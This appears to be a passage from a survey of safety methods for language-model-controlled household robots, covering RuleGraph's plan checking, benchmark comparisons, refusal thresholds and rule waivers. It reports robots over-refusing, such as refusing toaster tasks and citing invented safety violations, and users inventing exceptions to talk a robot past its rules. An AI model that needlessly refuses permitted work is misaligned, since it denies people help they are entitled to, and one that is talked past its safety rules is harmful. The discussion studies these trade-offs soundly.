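RuleGraph splits the instruction into sub-tasks, and a language model judges each one in the context of the whole, because steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Switching on the hob and putting a tea towel on it is one example. When steps combine dangerously, RuleGraph removes the smallest set that breaks the combination, describes the goal that remains, and checks whether that end state is safe. This check is important because a half-finished task can create a new hazard. For example, if the robot leaves out the pan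 but still switches on the hob, the empty hob stays on.

Next, RuleGraph writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans in pairs, checking them again at each stage. The checking model never receives the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve an unsafe plan. This process takes many queries, since eight rules can require 15 rounds of planning (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), each with up to seven attempts.

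The team wrote 97 long instructions, most of which combined ordinary household steps with one harmful step. A system handled an instruction correctly if it completed every safe part and did nothing harmful, or if it refused an instruction that had no safe part. All the systems used GPT-4o.

| System | Harmful part in the final plan | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, revised by a judge | 14.4% | 18.6% |
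| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan, which screens the instruction as a whole | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set, so it didn't avoid failures by refusing everything. Zero failures in 97 instructions is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The other systems' low scores count less against them than they seem to, because their designers built them to block unsafe plans and the team wrote this test to require something else. Replacing the separate plans with one plan for all rules lowered RuleGraph's score to 67.0%, so most of its lead comes from splitting up the instruction and setting a safe goal.

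Before planning, RuleGraph drops any rule that would make a legitimate sub-task impossible. This is sensible when a rule against picking up knives would stop the robot from putting one away. But if the model wrongly judges a harmful sub-task to be legitimate, this step can remove the rule that would have blocked it.

RuleGraph also works with symbolic actions such as "grab" and "put on", so the arm's motion still needs its own filter. The test measured what the robot did, but not whether it explained what it had left out. Without an explanation, someone might assume the oven was on.

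### How much refusal is too much

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a dilemma in which blind obedience risks safety and outright refusal risks people's trust and cooperation. The case for refusing readily is that a robot can't undo a burn or a spill, while a person can repeat or rephrase a request in seconds. But harmful requests are rare, so a robot that refuses readily will mostly refuse safe ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a judge with the error rates given above for Qwen3-VL-32B would usually catch it and would also refuse about 140 of the 999 safe requests.

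Changing a guard's threshold only trades missed harm against false alarms. When Karne and Balaji recalibrated their text guards to flag 1–3% of harmless robot instructions, the guards still let through 50–90% of the runs with implied harm. To get most guards to miss less than 50% of those runs, they had to accept false alarms on about 10% of harmless instructions.

The right threshold depends on how bad the harm would be. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the cost of carrying out a harmful request and $U$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is better when

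$$p > \frac{U}{U + H}$$

If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the robot should refuse when the probability of injury exceeds about 0.1%. If the worst outcome is a broken plate, which is only four times as bad as a needless refusal, the robot should refuse above 20%. A single threshold for all requests would be too lax for knives or too strict for plates. Needless refusals can also cause harm, as when a care robot won't bring a patient a drink, and this harm raises $U$.

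How researchers count over-refusal affects which robots score well. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) grades responses to harmless instructions from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (refusal with invented safety violations). Partial compliance or an unnecessary request for confirmation scores 3. Only scores of 4 and above count as over-refusal, so a robot that asked for confirmation before every movement would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

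### Who may waive a rule

The robot should first distinguish a permission from a factual claim. "I don't mind if my laptop gets wet" is a permission, while "the toaster is unplugged" is a claim the robot may be able to check. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, one model controlling a real robot refused half of its toaster trials because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. A refusal that names the missing fact tells the person what to fix, so they are less likely to argue than if the robot just said no.

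There are good reasons to let owners waive rules. The laptop is theirs, and generated rules are often unnecessary, as many of GPT-4o's were in the test by Brunke and colleagues. Without an override, a robot would follow the unnecessary rules indefinitely.

However, the person giving the instruction may not be the one at risk, and a robot that accepts exceptions gives people a reason to invent them. RoboGuard keeps the user's request away from the model that writes the rules, so nobody can talk that model out of a rule, not even an owner with a good reason. RuleGraph lets a language model decide which rules to drop because they block legitimate sub-tasks.

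A reasonable compromise is to let people waive only the rules that protect themselves or their property, and only for the current task. The owner could then let the robot carry water over their own laptop once, but not over a guest's, and nobody could permit it to hand a toddler a knife. The robot would need to record whom each rule protects and recognise who is speaking.

Some exceptions to a safety rule should depend on the robot's role, not on instructions it receives while working. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of construction sites, which a delivery robot should avoid but a disaster-response robot may have to enter to help victims. In such cases, the designer can write different rules for each robot before it starts work.
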